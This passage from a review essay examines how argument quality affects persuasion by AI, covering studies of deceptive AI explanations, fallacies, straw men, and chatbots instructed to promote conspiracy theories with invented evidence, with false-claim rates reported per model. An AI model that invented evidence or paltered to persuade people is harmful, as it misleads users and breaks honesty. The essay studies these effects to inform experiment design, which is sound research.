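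The paper gives two counts of observations. Its main analyses use 11,780, from the 589 people who judged headlines and made 20 ratings each. The other count, 23,840, comes from an earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), which counted headlines and trivia together, with 1,192 people making 20 ratings each.

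The following averages for headlines come from adding up the published regression coefficients.

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict alone | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Deceptive verdict alone | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Honest verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

With explanations, people who got deceptive feedback rated false headlines 1.03 points higher than people who got honest feedback. Without explanations, the gap was 0.71, so about seven-tenths of the effect occurred even when the AI gave no reasons. The proportion for true headlines was almost the same (1.01 out of 1.41).

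Danry and colleagues then compared valid with invalid explanations. Deceptive feedback with a valid explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.92. Invalid explanations reduced this effect by 0.35 (p = 0.02), to 0.57, or about 62% of its size. With a standard error of 0.14, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.6. On true headlines, valid and invalid explanations both lowered belief by about 1.2 points. On false trivia statements, invalid explanations reduced the effect by 0.13 out of 1.20, which was not statistically significant.

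The researchers write in their discussion that they did not find an effect of invalid explanations on belief in false headlines. This seems to contradict the remaining 0.57, but it is unclear what that number compares. According to their text, the analysis covered only the 6,000 ratings by people who saw explanations, yet the published regression lists all 11,780. The averages suggest that the larger number is right. For false headlines with deceptive feedback, the regression gives 2.58 in the valid category and 2.35 in the invalid one, but deceptive explanations averaged 2.64 overall, which is higher than both. The valid category therefore probably includes people who saw only a bare verdict. If so, the valid explanations persuaded better than the regression suggests, and 62% is too high. The invalid ones, at 2.35, did about as well as a bare deceptive verdict, at 2.39, so people may have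 ignored the bad explanations and still believed the verdict.

That would be some evidence of reason-responsiveness, but the experiment did not cleanly compare strong and weak versions. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were attached to different headlines. Only a handful of the 28 headlines can have been both false and paired with an invalid explanation, and those few may have been harder to believe. The trivia results have a different problem. One example that Danry and colleagues print classes "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so if the mistake also got into the data, some of the "deceptive" explanations were correct.

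The researchers also found that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking did not resist deception significantly better. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by a verdict without an explanation, but adding an explanation did not widen the gap between them and people who trusted AI less. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation.

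The experiment used GPT-3, which was the most advanced model available at the time but is several generations behind the models of 2026. A current model would probably leave fewer obvious gaps in an explanation unless someone asked for them, and readers might miss more of the gaps that remained.

### Emotional wording and fallacies

*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether emotional tone makes fallacies harder to spot. It kept the fallacies the same, varied the tone, and asked readers what was wrong with the arguments. Danry and colleagues varied the logic of explanations but did not ask readers what was wrong with them.

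People wrote the fallacious arguments. Chen and colleagues started with a collection of about 2,500 short examples from educational websites, kept the five types in the table above, and removed duplicates and arguments that made no sense on their own, which left 538. They then asked eight language models to make arguments more emotional without changing the reasoning. One argument, an appeal to popularity, was that more and more people keep ferrets as pets, so ferrets must make wonderful companions. A model added, "Imagine the joy of watching them playfully dart around the room". Other rewrites told a personal story or replaced neutral words with loaded ones.

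In a trial with human raters, the models made the arguments more emotional in 94% of cases and preserved the fallacy in 89%. But in 74% of cases, the raters perceived a different emotion from the intended one. Chen and colleagues used the four best models and the three best kinds of rewriting to assemble 1,000 arguments for the main study.

Readers in the main study said whether each argument contained a fallacy, and if so, which type. The researchers scored the second task with F1, which combines two proportions:

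- *Precision*: of the arguments that a reader labelled as a given type, the share that really were that type.
- *Recall*: of the arguments that really were that type, the share that the reader labelled correctly.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a reader labels ten arguments "false cause" and gets six right, in a set that contains twelve false-cause arguments. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a reader can't score well by calling everything a false cause.

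Emotional wording lowered F1 by 14.5% on average, and accuracy on the yes-or-no question by 5.5%. Both figures are relative, so an F1 of 0.55 would fall to about 0.47 and an accuracy of 70% to about 66%. Readers' mistakes may not explain all of the loss. Rewriting changed the reasoning in 11% of the trial cases, and if it also did so in some of these arguments, a reader who named a different fallacy may have been right about the rewritten text. Choosing the best models should have reduced this problem but probably didn't remove it.

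The readers rated the emotional arguments only slightly more convincing than the originals. They also rated arguments more convincing when they had found no fallacy in them. Spotting a fallacy may make people less likely to be persuaded, but the influence could also run the other way, because someone who already likes ferrets has less reason to look for a flaw in an argument for keeping them. Readers detected fallacies better when they perceived enjoyment than when they perceived fear or sadness, but all three emotions were associated with higher convincingness ratings.

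This study can't measure a quality effect because it included no sound argument for the same claim. It shows that experimenters should keep the emotional tone of the strong and weak versions equal. If the weak version is more emotional, readers may overlook its flaws, which would make the measured quality effect too small.

### Spotting a fallacy and resisting it

Chen and colleagues' readers knew that they were looking for fallacies, whereas someone reading a chatbot's answer about ferrets usually isn't looking for them. A reader resists a fallacy if the argument persuades her less than a better one would have, and being able to name the fallacy on request doesn't guarantee this. She may not use that skill when nobody asks her to, or she may correctly identify the appeal to popularity and still end up keener on ferrets because the argument made her picture one. Danry and colleagues measured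 only belief, so they can't tell whether readers of the invalid explanations noticed the missing link or just learned less from them.

A Finnish experiment published in 2024 tested something close to the skill. Its 1,325 participants read 50 fallacies one at a time and rated how well justified each was, from 1 (very poorly) to 5 (very well). People had written the arguments, which were for and against legal cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, nuclear power and limits on immigration. The participants had instructions to be objective and consider only the justification. On average they rated every type of fallacy below the middle of the scale, but not equally far below:

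| Fallacy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Personal attack | 1.71 |
| Appeal to nature (natural, therefore good) | 2.19 |
| Circular reasoning | 2.41 |
| Appeal to ignorance (not disproved, therefore true) | 2.61 |
| Slippery slope (a small step leads to disaster, without evidence) | 2.67 |

A weak version of an argument built on personal attacks would probably produce a larger quality effect than one built on slippery slopes, so experimenters who use only one fallacy can't generalise their results to all fallacies.

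The participants rated fallacies for their own side 2.63 and those for the other side 1.98. Their attitudes explained about 21% of the variation in the ratings, on average, and their thinking styles and scientific literacy together explained about 7%. Open-minded thinking and scientific reasoning helped most, particularly with fallacies for the participant's own side. Need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking, made no difference overall once the researchers took the other traits into account. The experiment included 20 strong arguments as filler, but the analysis covered only the fallacies, so a participant who rated every argument harshly would have looked as good at detecting fallacies as one who could tell good arguments from bad.

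*(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) studied how using a *straw man*, a misrepresentation of an opponent's position that makes it easier to attack, affects the speaker. Participants read six exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity, and speaker B argued for the other. Speaker B first restated A's position accurately, misrepresented it, or did not restate it, and then made the same argument in all three versions. In a pretest, 81 other people rated the accuracy of the fair restatements at 4.88 out of 7 and the straw men at 2.54, so readers could see the distortion when asked about it.

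Two hundred people then rated how trustworthy speaker B was, and another 200 rated how reasonable B's reply was, both on seven-point scales. When B used a straw man, trustworthiness ratings were 0.35 to 0.39 points lower and reasonableness ratings were 0.67 to 0.74 points lower than when B gave a fair restatement or none. People did not rate B as significantly more trustworthy for giving a fair restatement than for giving none.

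An argument can lose readers' trust and still persuade them, and the older studies that Younis reviews found conflicting effects on persuasion. In 2009, Bizer and colleagues asked people to choose between two invented political candidates, one of whom sometimes used a straw man. The straw man made no difference overall. It helped the candidate among people who believed that the election was in a distant state, but had no effect on people who believed that it was in their own. The elaboration likelihood model would predict this if straw men work on people who aren't thinking hard. Schumann and colleagues, however, found that people agreed less with speakers who used a straw man than with speakers who made comparable fair replies. People also found straw men less acceptable when the French word *puisque* ("since") introduced them, perhaps because the word drew attention to the claim.

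Readers in all of Younis's exchanges could see speaker A's own words, so they could check whether A had been misrepresented. Chatbot users can do the same when the chatbot restates what they just said, and would probably notice a distortion. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise the case against a congestion charge has nothing to compare the answer with, so a straw man may be much more effective there than these experiments suggest.

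Younis did not ask participants in the main experiments whether they had spotted the misrepresentation, because the question might have made them read more suspiciously. A study of AI-written fallacies should therefore use two groups. The first would read a sound or a fallacious version and give only its opinion, and the second would be asked to look for the fallacy. If most of the second group found it but both versions persuaded the first group equally, readers would be able to spot the fallacy but would not do so unprompted. If hardly anyone in the second group found it and the sound version still persuaded the first group more, the experimenter should look for another difference between the messages, such as how specific they are.

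### Positions that have no strong version

In the cases so far, the experimenter has been able to write a strong version of the argument without the weak version's flaw. For some positions that may be impossible. A valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion, so any argument for a false claim must have a false premise or a gap in its reasoning.

*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoFa, a benchmark of how well language models resist fallacies, built from 1,952 questions that each have one verifiable answer. To produce arguments for a wrong answer to each question, one language model collected true facts from Wikipedia and another, based on DeepSeek-R1, invented plausible false ones. Ten writers then combined these into arguments, each using a different fallacy, and a further model checked that the intended fallacy was there. For example, a writer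 might argue that silicon is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust because sand is mostly silicon dioxide. (The right answer is oxygen.) The premise is roughly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since sand is only a small part of the crust and silicon dioxide is more than half oxygen by weight.

Suppose an experimenter asks a model for a strong and a weak case for silicon. The strong case will at best contain a less obvious mistake, so the two versions will differ little. If readers then respond almost equally to both, the experimenter could wrongly conclude that they don't care about reasons. Comparing topics makes the problem worse. Argument quality might have a larger effect for true claims than for false ones only because better arguments exist for the true ones.

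Models might also argue less soundly for false claims than they could, or refuse to argue for them. Shen and colleagues can't tell whether this happens, because they instructed the models to write fallacies and tested other models as the audience. Some false claims also have good arguments for them. For example, a careful study whose result later failed to replicate was a good reason to believe its conclusion at the time. So the experimenter has to check separately for each position that the strong version really is strong, for instance by asking trained judges before any reader sees the messages.

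The rule about valid arguments also complicates the results of Danry and colleagues. A valid explanation of why a false headline is true must contain at least one falsehood, but an invalid one can consist entirely of true statements, such as real facts about Newsmax. Readers in the experiment who found these valid explanations more convincing had no easy way to detect the falsehoods.

Shen and colleagues also took a precaution against the effect of mere assertion. Before presenting a fallacious argument, they gave the model the bare false claim and dropped the question if the model accepted it. Any later change of answer was then less likely to be a response to assertion alone, though it could still be a response to the invented facts, which they did not separate from the fallacies. With human readers, experimenters could serve the same purpose without dropping anyone by showing one group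 only the claim "a congestion charge will speed up the buses". That group's average would show how much an AI persuades by assertion alone, and the experimenters could then see whether a fallacious argument adds anything.

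## Factual accuracy as the measure of quality

An argument can be free of fallacies and still be worthless because its facts are wrong. "Buses got faster in thirty cities with a charge, and ours is much like them" is a good argument if the figures are real, but not if a chatbot made them up. Language models can invent figures as easily as they can report them, so one proposal is to count their arguments as strong if the factual claims are true.

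Unlike a pretest, factual accuracy doesn't depend on how readers react, so an experiment that uses it to measure argument quality isn't circular. Using it also avoids the dispute over which critical questions to ask, and software can check it in thousands of messages.

### How researchers check the claims

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories and then checked the chatbots' claims in five steps:

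1. A language model splits each message into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions, advice and rhetoric.
2. A model keeps the claims that are specific enough to check. "Bus journeys got four minutes shorter" would stay in, and "traffic is a problem for many cities" would not.
3. A model labels each claim as supporting or opposing the theory.
4. Perplexity's Sonar, a language model that searches the web, scores each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true).
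5. The researchers average the scores of the claims that support the chatbot's side, and count every claim that scores below 40 as false.

The researchers used Sonar to check 95,707 claims from the first three of their four experiments. A conversation contained about 35 claims, of which 12 or 13 were both specific and relevant to the theory. Earlier work found that Sonar agrees well with professional fact-checkers, though it presumably does worse on claims that nobody has written about.

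The average treats all claims as equally important. Suppose a message about the congestion charge makes four claims, which score 95, 95, 90 and 20. The average is 75 and a quarter of the claims are false, whichever claim scores 20. If the false claim is the date the charge began, the error barely weakens the argument. If it is the claim that buses got faster, and the other three give the date, the price and the mayor's name, the argument has no support left.

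### True claims that mislead

Suppose, using invented figures, that thirty cities have a congestion charge. Bus journeys got four minutes shorter in six of them and one minute longer in the other twenty-four. The average change is (6 × 4 − 24 × 1) / 30 = 0, so the evidence gives no reason to expect faster buses. A chatbot arguing for the charge describes the six successful cities, with correct names, dates and bus times, and leaves out the rest. Every claim would score close to 100 for accuracy, but a reader who trusted the message would reasonably expect to save four minutes.

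This is called *paltering*, using true statements to create a false impression. Costello and colleagues distinguish an argument's local truth (whether each claim is true) from its global truth (whether the conclusion is true). Their software measures local truth. Checking the claims one at a time can't reveal the argument's fault, but asking whether the six cities were typical would. True statements may also be irrelevant to the conclusion, like the facts about Newsmax in GPT-3's explanation.

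Accuracy is therefore only one requirement for a good argument, and an experimenter who measures it still needs the standards of argument theory to judge the others.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are useful for testing whether true arguments persuade better, because nearly all the popular ones are false. The fact-checking software classed 91% of those in the four experiments as false and 2% as true. The researchers recruited 3,996 Americans and asked each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers then randomly assigned these participants to talk to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Afterwards, the participants rated the theory again.

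In three of the experiments, the researchers explicitly allowed the chatbot to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. In the other, they told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the next two used the ordinary version. The fourth used newer models from four companies.

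| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The changes are differences between each person's ratings before and after the conversation. The experiments had no control group. But in earlier work, people who talked to an AI about something else hardly changed their minds about a conspiracy theory, so these changes are probably close to the persuasive effects.

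When GPT-4o could invent evidence, it persuaded people of conspiracy theories about as well as it dissuaded them. People also thought better of the chatbot that argued for the theory. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the chatbot on the other side, and said that it told them more that was new. Its claims were less accurate, averaging 65 on the 100-point scale against 77. A pretest that relied on ratings of strength would have picked the less accurate arguments as the strong ones. (One sentence of the paper, about all four experiments together, gives the better ratings to the chatbot that argued against the theory. This conflicts with the paper's abstract and discussion and is probably a slip.)

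### The effect of requiring accuracy

Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory from 11.9 points to 4.6. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to support the theory, the model didn't try to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which explains part of the drop. In the others, the model kept about 64% of the effect it had when it could invent evidence, a rise of roughly 8 points by calculation from the published averages.

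The second and third experiments come close to comparing strong and weak versions, since their chatbots argued for the same kind of position with more and less accurate claims. If accuracy defines quality, the accurate case is the strong version. It persuaded people less, with a quality effect of about 8 − 12 = −4 points.

The likely reason is that a chatbot arguing for a false theory has little good evidence. If it can invent evidence, its case looks better, and readers respond to how the case looks. Requiring accuracy made no significant difference to the chatbot that argued against the theories, which had plenty of true evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that methods that made models more persuasive on political issues also made their claims less accurate.

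The −4 is only a rough estimate. The second and third experiments recruited people separately, and participants in the second were eleven years older on average, although Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between age and how far people moved. The researchers also didn't preregister the third experiment, so they treat its results as exploratory.

Other results suggest that readers respond little to accuracy. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, ordinary GPT-4o raised belief in the theory by 11.5 points, almost as much as its overall average. Gemini's share of false claims was more than twice as large as Claude's, and it persuaded somewhat less. Grok's share was nearly as large as Gemini's, but it persuaded nearly as well as Claude. These models differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the comparison can't show that false claims made no difference, but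 it gives no sign that readers noticed them.

### The findings that favoured truth

When both sides had to be accurate, arguing against the theories worked better than arguing for them (11.0 points versus 4.6). The difference shrank to 3.1 points (95% interval 0.1 to 6.1) when the researchers counted only conversations in which the model was willing to argue for the theory, or would have been if asked. This is some evidence that people follow the better-supported side when neither side makes things up. But the difference doesn't measure the effect of argument quality, because the two chatbots argued for different positions.

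When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one of the newer models, to promote conspiracy theories, it tried to in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%. People in these conversations ended up believing the theory 14 points less. This is good news about the model's safeguards, but it has no bearing on whether readers can recognise a bad argument, since most of them weren't given one.

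Arguing against a theory also produced more very large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. This may be because decisive evidence exists only on the true side. The scale may also account for part of the difference. The average starting rating was 55, so more people had room for a large fall than for a large rise. For example, someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can rise by only 35.

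Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, everyone who had talked to the chatbot that supported their theory read that it might have used false information, then talked to another chatbot that rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. People changed their minds when a chatbot told them which claims were false, but they might not have been able to identify those claims on their own.

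In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After a conversation against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations in favour of the theory raised this proportion by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, perhaps because sharing something false damages their reputation. Even people whose belief hadn't changed became less willing to share the theory after hearing the case against it. But nobody posted anything, and people can be cautious about sharing a doubtful claim without knowing that it is false.

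### Conversations without facts

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence while still arguing for a candidate. According to Science in Poland, this reduced the persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

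The results for stated votes are less consistent. In Canada, the chatbot that supported Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, raised the share of participants who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points when it could use facts and by 2.5 when it couldn't. The researchers found no significant difference between chatbots with and without facts for his rival Mark Carney or for either Polish candidate. Stated votes are a cruder measure than a rating, so the researchers may have missed some real differences.

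The chatbots' factual claims were also not always true. In all three countries, Lin and colleagues found more inaccurate claims from the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates, even though, as a commentary quoted in Nature Asia (2025) points out, the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. Facts made the clearest difference to votes for Poilievre, whose chatbots were the less accurate of the two in Canada. One candidate in one election is thin evidence, but it fits the conspiracy experiments.

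*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested how well conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories when the facts are removed. Participants already believed the theories they named, with an average belief rating of about 82. In the first of two studies, with 1,290 Americans, an ordinary persuasive conversation with GPT-4 reduced belief by 10.9 points, while a conversation without facts reduced it by 3.8.

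| | Ordinary conversation | Conversation without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Persuade people that their theory is unsupported, based on their own reasoning | Persuade them without counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations or other appeals to reason, but be clear that the theory is false |
| Specific factual claims per conversation | 12 or 13 | 0.7 |
| What the model relied on | Rebuttals of the participant's evidence, alternative explanations, sources | Analogies, stories, appeals to think about the people affected |
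| Fall in belief | 10.9 points | 3.8 points |

The instruction ruled out reasoning as well as facts, and the model used other material instead. In a conversation about the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, it would ask the participant to think of the victims and first responders. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction removed several features at once. They found no difference between the two kinds of conversation on their measure of rapport, which includes finding common ground and acknowledging people's feelings.

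The conversation without facts gave hardly any reasons, so it is not a weak version in Petty and Cacioppo's sense, which would give bad reasons. The difference of about 7 points (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4) shows that most of the persuasion came from something in the factual material. It does not show that people would have noticed if the material had been worse, and thirteen invented facts might have persuaded them just as well.

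The condition is more useful for estimating how much an AI can lower belief in a theory by simply asserting that it is false and appealing to feeling. In the second study, which had 903 participants and used the newer GPT-5.2, a control group that chatted about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system became 1.4 points less convinced of their theories. If the same drift occurred in the first study, assertion and appeals to feeling lowered belief by about 2.4 points, and the ordinary conversation by about 9.5.

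Other conditions make some alternative explanations less likely. When the researchers told GPT-4 to be brief, it used about half as many words and a third fewer claims, yet belief fell by 13.8 points, no less than in the ordinary conversation. If people had been responding to the number of arguments, the shorter conversations should have persuaded them less. When the researchers told the model to inform people about the evidence and not to persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points. In the second study, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. But the first study could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so some of these changes may have had a small effect.

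Costello and colleagues asked people whose belief had fallen what had persuaded them. Most mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims, and few mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. People don't always know what changed their minds, but these accounts match the experiment's results.

### Questions with checkable answers

Conspiracy theories differ in how clearly false they are, but quiz questions have a right answer, so researchers can measure directly whether an AI's persuasion made people more accurate.

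Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some people took the quiz alone, and others chatted with a persuader, who was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers could earn money for correct answers, and human persuaders for successful persuasion. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be unhelpful and might be an AI. They were not allowed to search the web.

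| Persuader | Chose the right answer when persuader argued for it | Chose the wrong answer when persuader argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

People followed Claude to the right answer almost twice as often as to the wrong one, but its truthful arguments may not have been more persuasive, because many people would have chosen the right answer without help. If people on their own had got 71% of the questions right, Claude's truthful arguments would have raised the share of right answers from 71% to 88.6%, and its deceptive arguments would have raised the share of wrong answers from 29% to 45.7%. Both are gains of about 17 points, so truth would have had no advantage. If people on their own did worse than 71%, the truthful arguments had the larger effect, and if they did better, the deceptive ones did.

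Liu and colleagues compared the persuaded groups with the people who took the quiz alone, and found that Claude significantly increased accuracy when it was truthful and decreased it when it was deceptive. They suggest that Claude was more persuasive than people because it expressed more conviction. Conviction is a cue that works equally well for a wrong answer. Quiz takers also followed the AI less often as the quiz went on, which the researchers attribute to people discovering that it was unreliable. People need feedback about who was right to learn this, and someone who asks a chatbot about a congestion charge may not get any for years.

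Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who had to work out whether an AI was right. They asked 192 people four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a probability for their answer, questioned GPT-3.5 as much as they liked, and then gave a probability again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had tested the model beforehand and chosen questions so that it answered three of the four correctly.

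They measured how far people moved in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a probability p. People moved 1.51 towards the model's answer when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started undecided, at 50% (log-odds of 0), would end up about 82% confident in a right answer but only about 69% confident in a wrong one.

People were evidently somewhat able to resist the wrong answers, but perhaps not by judging the arguments. GPT-3.5 didn't always defend its earlier answer. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people answered correctly although the model's earlier answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had supported the correct answer. In most of the others, people had drawn contradictions out of the model, or had questioned it from several angles and put the answers together. A reader of a fixed message can't do this, so being able to question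 a chatbot may make some bad arguments easier to detect. Participants were still less accurate than the model alone (71% against 75%), so on these questions they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. They moved less towards the model's answer overall and were more accurate when the model was wrong, but they were not more accurate across all the questions.

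### Apparent and actual evidence

These experiments show that people respond to claims that look like evidence, but not that they can tell whether the evidence is real. *Apparent evidence* is any claim that would support the position if it were true, such as a bus time from another city. *Actual evidence* is apparent evidence that is also true and doesn't mislead by what it leaves out, so an invented bus time is strong apparent evidence but not actual evidence.

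Removing factual claims from a conversation removes the true and the invented ones together, so if the AI becomes less persuasive, people may have been responding to either. To separate them, an experimenter needs three messages about the congestion charge. The first contains only the claim that the charge will speed up the buses. The second adds the true claim that journeys got four minutes shorter in a named city. The third attributes the same four minutes to a similar city that has never had a charge. The invented evidence has to describe the same benefit in the same detail, because an AI that is free to invent evidence will usually invent something better, as in the conspiracy experiments.

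Suppose the message without evidence has a persuasive effect of 3 points, and the messages with true and invented evidence each have an effect of 6. People have then responded to the evidence, but its truth made no difference. It would be unfair to call them irrational, because a false bus time looks the same on the page as a true one, and a reader who has found chatbots mostly reliable has some reason to believe it. If the message with invented evidence had an effect of only 3, readers would have been able to tell the difference, either because they knew something about the city or because the claim itself seemed implausible.

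An experimenter would have to correct the invented evidence afterwards, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that this is possible. But a correction, or a single conversation with an accurate AI, may not make people better at judging the next claim they read. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), talking to an AI reduced people's belief in misinformation but did not give them a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones.

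Readers may not catch invented evidence even if they can look it up, which the quiz takers weren't allowed to do. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and could search the web to check them. After their research, they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

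## Rating arguments on value-laden issues where experts disagree

Fact-checkers can establish whether gun deaths fell after a law came in, but not whether the law was worth the loss of freedom. Many persuasion experiments use issues that involve both facts and values, such as gun control, immigration and abortion. A criminologist may be an expert on what a gun law does, but her training gives her no special authority on how much a gun owner's freedom is worth. If an experimenter asks her to rate an argument for the law, her answer may reflect the evidence or her politics, and the experimenter can't tell which from a single rating.

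An expert's rating can still be informative on these issues if she rates how well the reasons support the conclusion, rather than whether the conclusion is right. To do that, she has to examine the parts of the argument separately.

### Four ratings for one argument

An argument for a policy usually makes claims about what the policy does and a judgement about how much that matters. Experts can rate the following parts separately:

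- *Truth of the premises.* Are the factual claims true, as far as anyone can tell?
- *Relevance.* If they are true, do they bear on the result that the argument promises?
- *Sufficiency.* Do they together give enough support to accept that the policy would have this result?
- *Weight of the value.* How much should the result count against what the policy costs?

Suppose two criminologists, one in favour of a three-day waiting period for handguns and one against it, rate this argument from 1 to 5 (the figures are invented): "Gun suicides fell by 7% in the ten states that made buyers wait three days for a handgun, and did not fall in similar states without the rule. A waiting period would therefore prevent some suicides here. Saving those lives matters more than letting people take a gun home at once, so our state should adopt the rule."

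| Part | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the premises | 4 | 4 |
| Relevance | 5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 4 | 4 |
| Weight of the value | 5 | 2 |

The opponent accepts that the rule would save some lives, but she thinks a woman whose former partner is threatening her should not have to wait three days for the means to defend herself. If the experimenter had asked for one overall rating, the supporter might have given a 5 and the opponent a 2, which would have looked like a disagreement about the evidence.

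The experimenter can now write a weak version that differs only in its evidence, for instance by citing a single state where gun suicides fell in the year after the rule began. Both criminologists would lower their rating for sufficiency and keep their other ratings the same, so they would agree on which version is stronger even though one of them rejects the conclusion.

This works only if the experts judge whether the premises are sufficient to support the argument's intermediate factual claim, that the rule would prevent some suicides. If the experimenter asks whether the premises are enough to justify adopting the rule, the opponent will say no, however good the studies are. Values can affect even the narrower judgment, since someone who thinks a waiting period does serious harm may reasonably demand stronger evidence before calling it "enough". Asking the experts how probable it is that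 the rule would reduce suicides avoids some of this problem, because they don't have to decide how much evidence is enough.

The four ratings are less useful for arguments about rights. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) discusses an argument that everyone, even a murderer, has an inalienable right to life, and that executing someone violates it. The argument has no statistics to check, and its main premise is the disputed value, so the first and fourth ratings become the same question. Experts can still judge whether the premise is relevant. A weak version could argue from the right to a fair trial, which an execution after a fair trial does not violate. But much of the abortion debate consists of arguments like this, and they leave an experimenter less to vary.

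### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

Wachsmuth and colleagues, computational linguists who wanted software to assess arguments, combined older theories into a scheme of 15 ratings. One covers overall quality, three cover the main aspects in the table below, and eleven cover parts of those aspects.

| Aspect | What the rater judges | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Whether the premises support the conclusion | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
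| Effectiveness | Whether the text persuades its audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style, arrangement |
| Reasonableness | Whether the text helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept | Acceptability to the whole audience, relevance to resolving the issue, rebuttal of foreseeable objections |

An experimenter testing whether people respond to reasons should sort the messages by cogency. Sorting by effectiveness would bring back the circularity O'Keefe identified, since an effective text is by definition one that persuades. Reasonableness has some of the same problem because it depends partly on what the audience will accept.

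The three parts of cogency are close to the first three of the four ratings, though Wachsmuth and colleagues ask whether a premise is acceptable, meaning rationally worthy of belief, rather than whether it is true, because its truth is often unclear. This lets them rate the argument about the right to life. But a rater who denies that murderers have this right will give the argument a low score for cogency, because the scheme has no separate rating for the value. An experimenter who uses the scheme for political messages would benefit from adding one.

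Raters may also find it hard to separate cogency from effectiveness. Three raters scored 304 short arguments from online debates, and their scores for the two had an average correlation of 0.81. Cogent arguments may be more persuasive, or raters may give high scores for everything to arguments they like. In either case, a panel that has rated "cogency" may have partly rated how persuasive it expects the argument to be.

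### Krippendorff's alpha

Before an experimenter relies on a panel's ratings, the panel members should have rated the same arguments independently, so that the experimenter can see how far they agree. The percentage of identical ratings is misleading, because people who guess will sometimes agree. *Krippendorff's alpha*, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

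α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is how often two ratings drawn at random from all the panel's ratings would differ. Alpha is 1 when the raters agree completely, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

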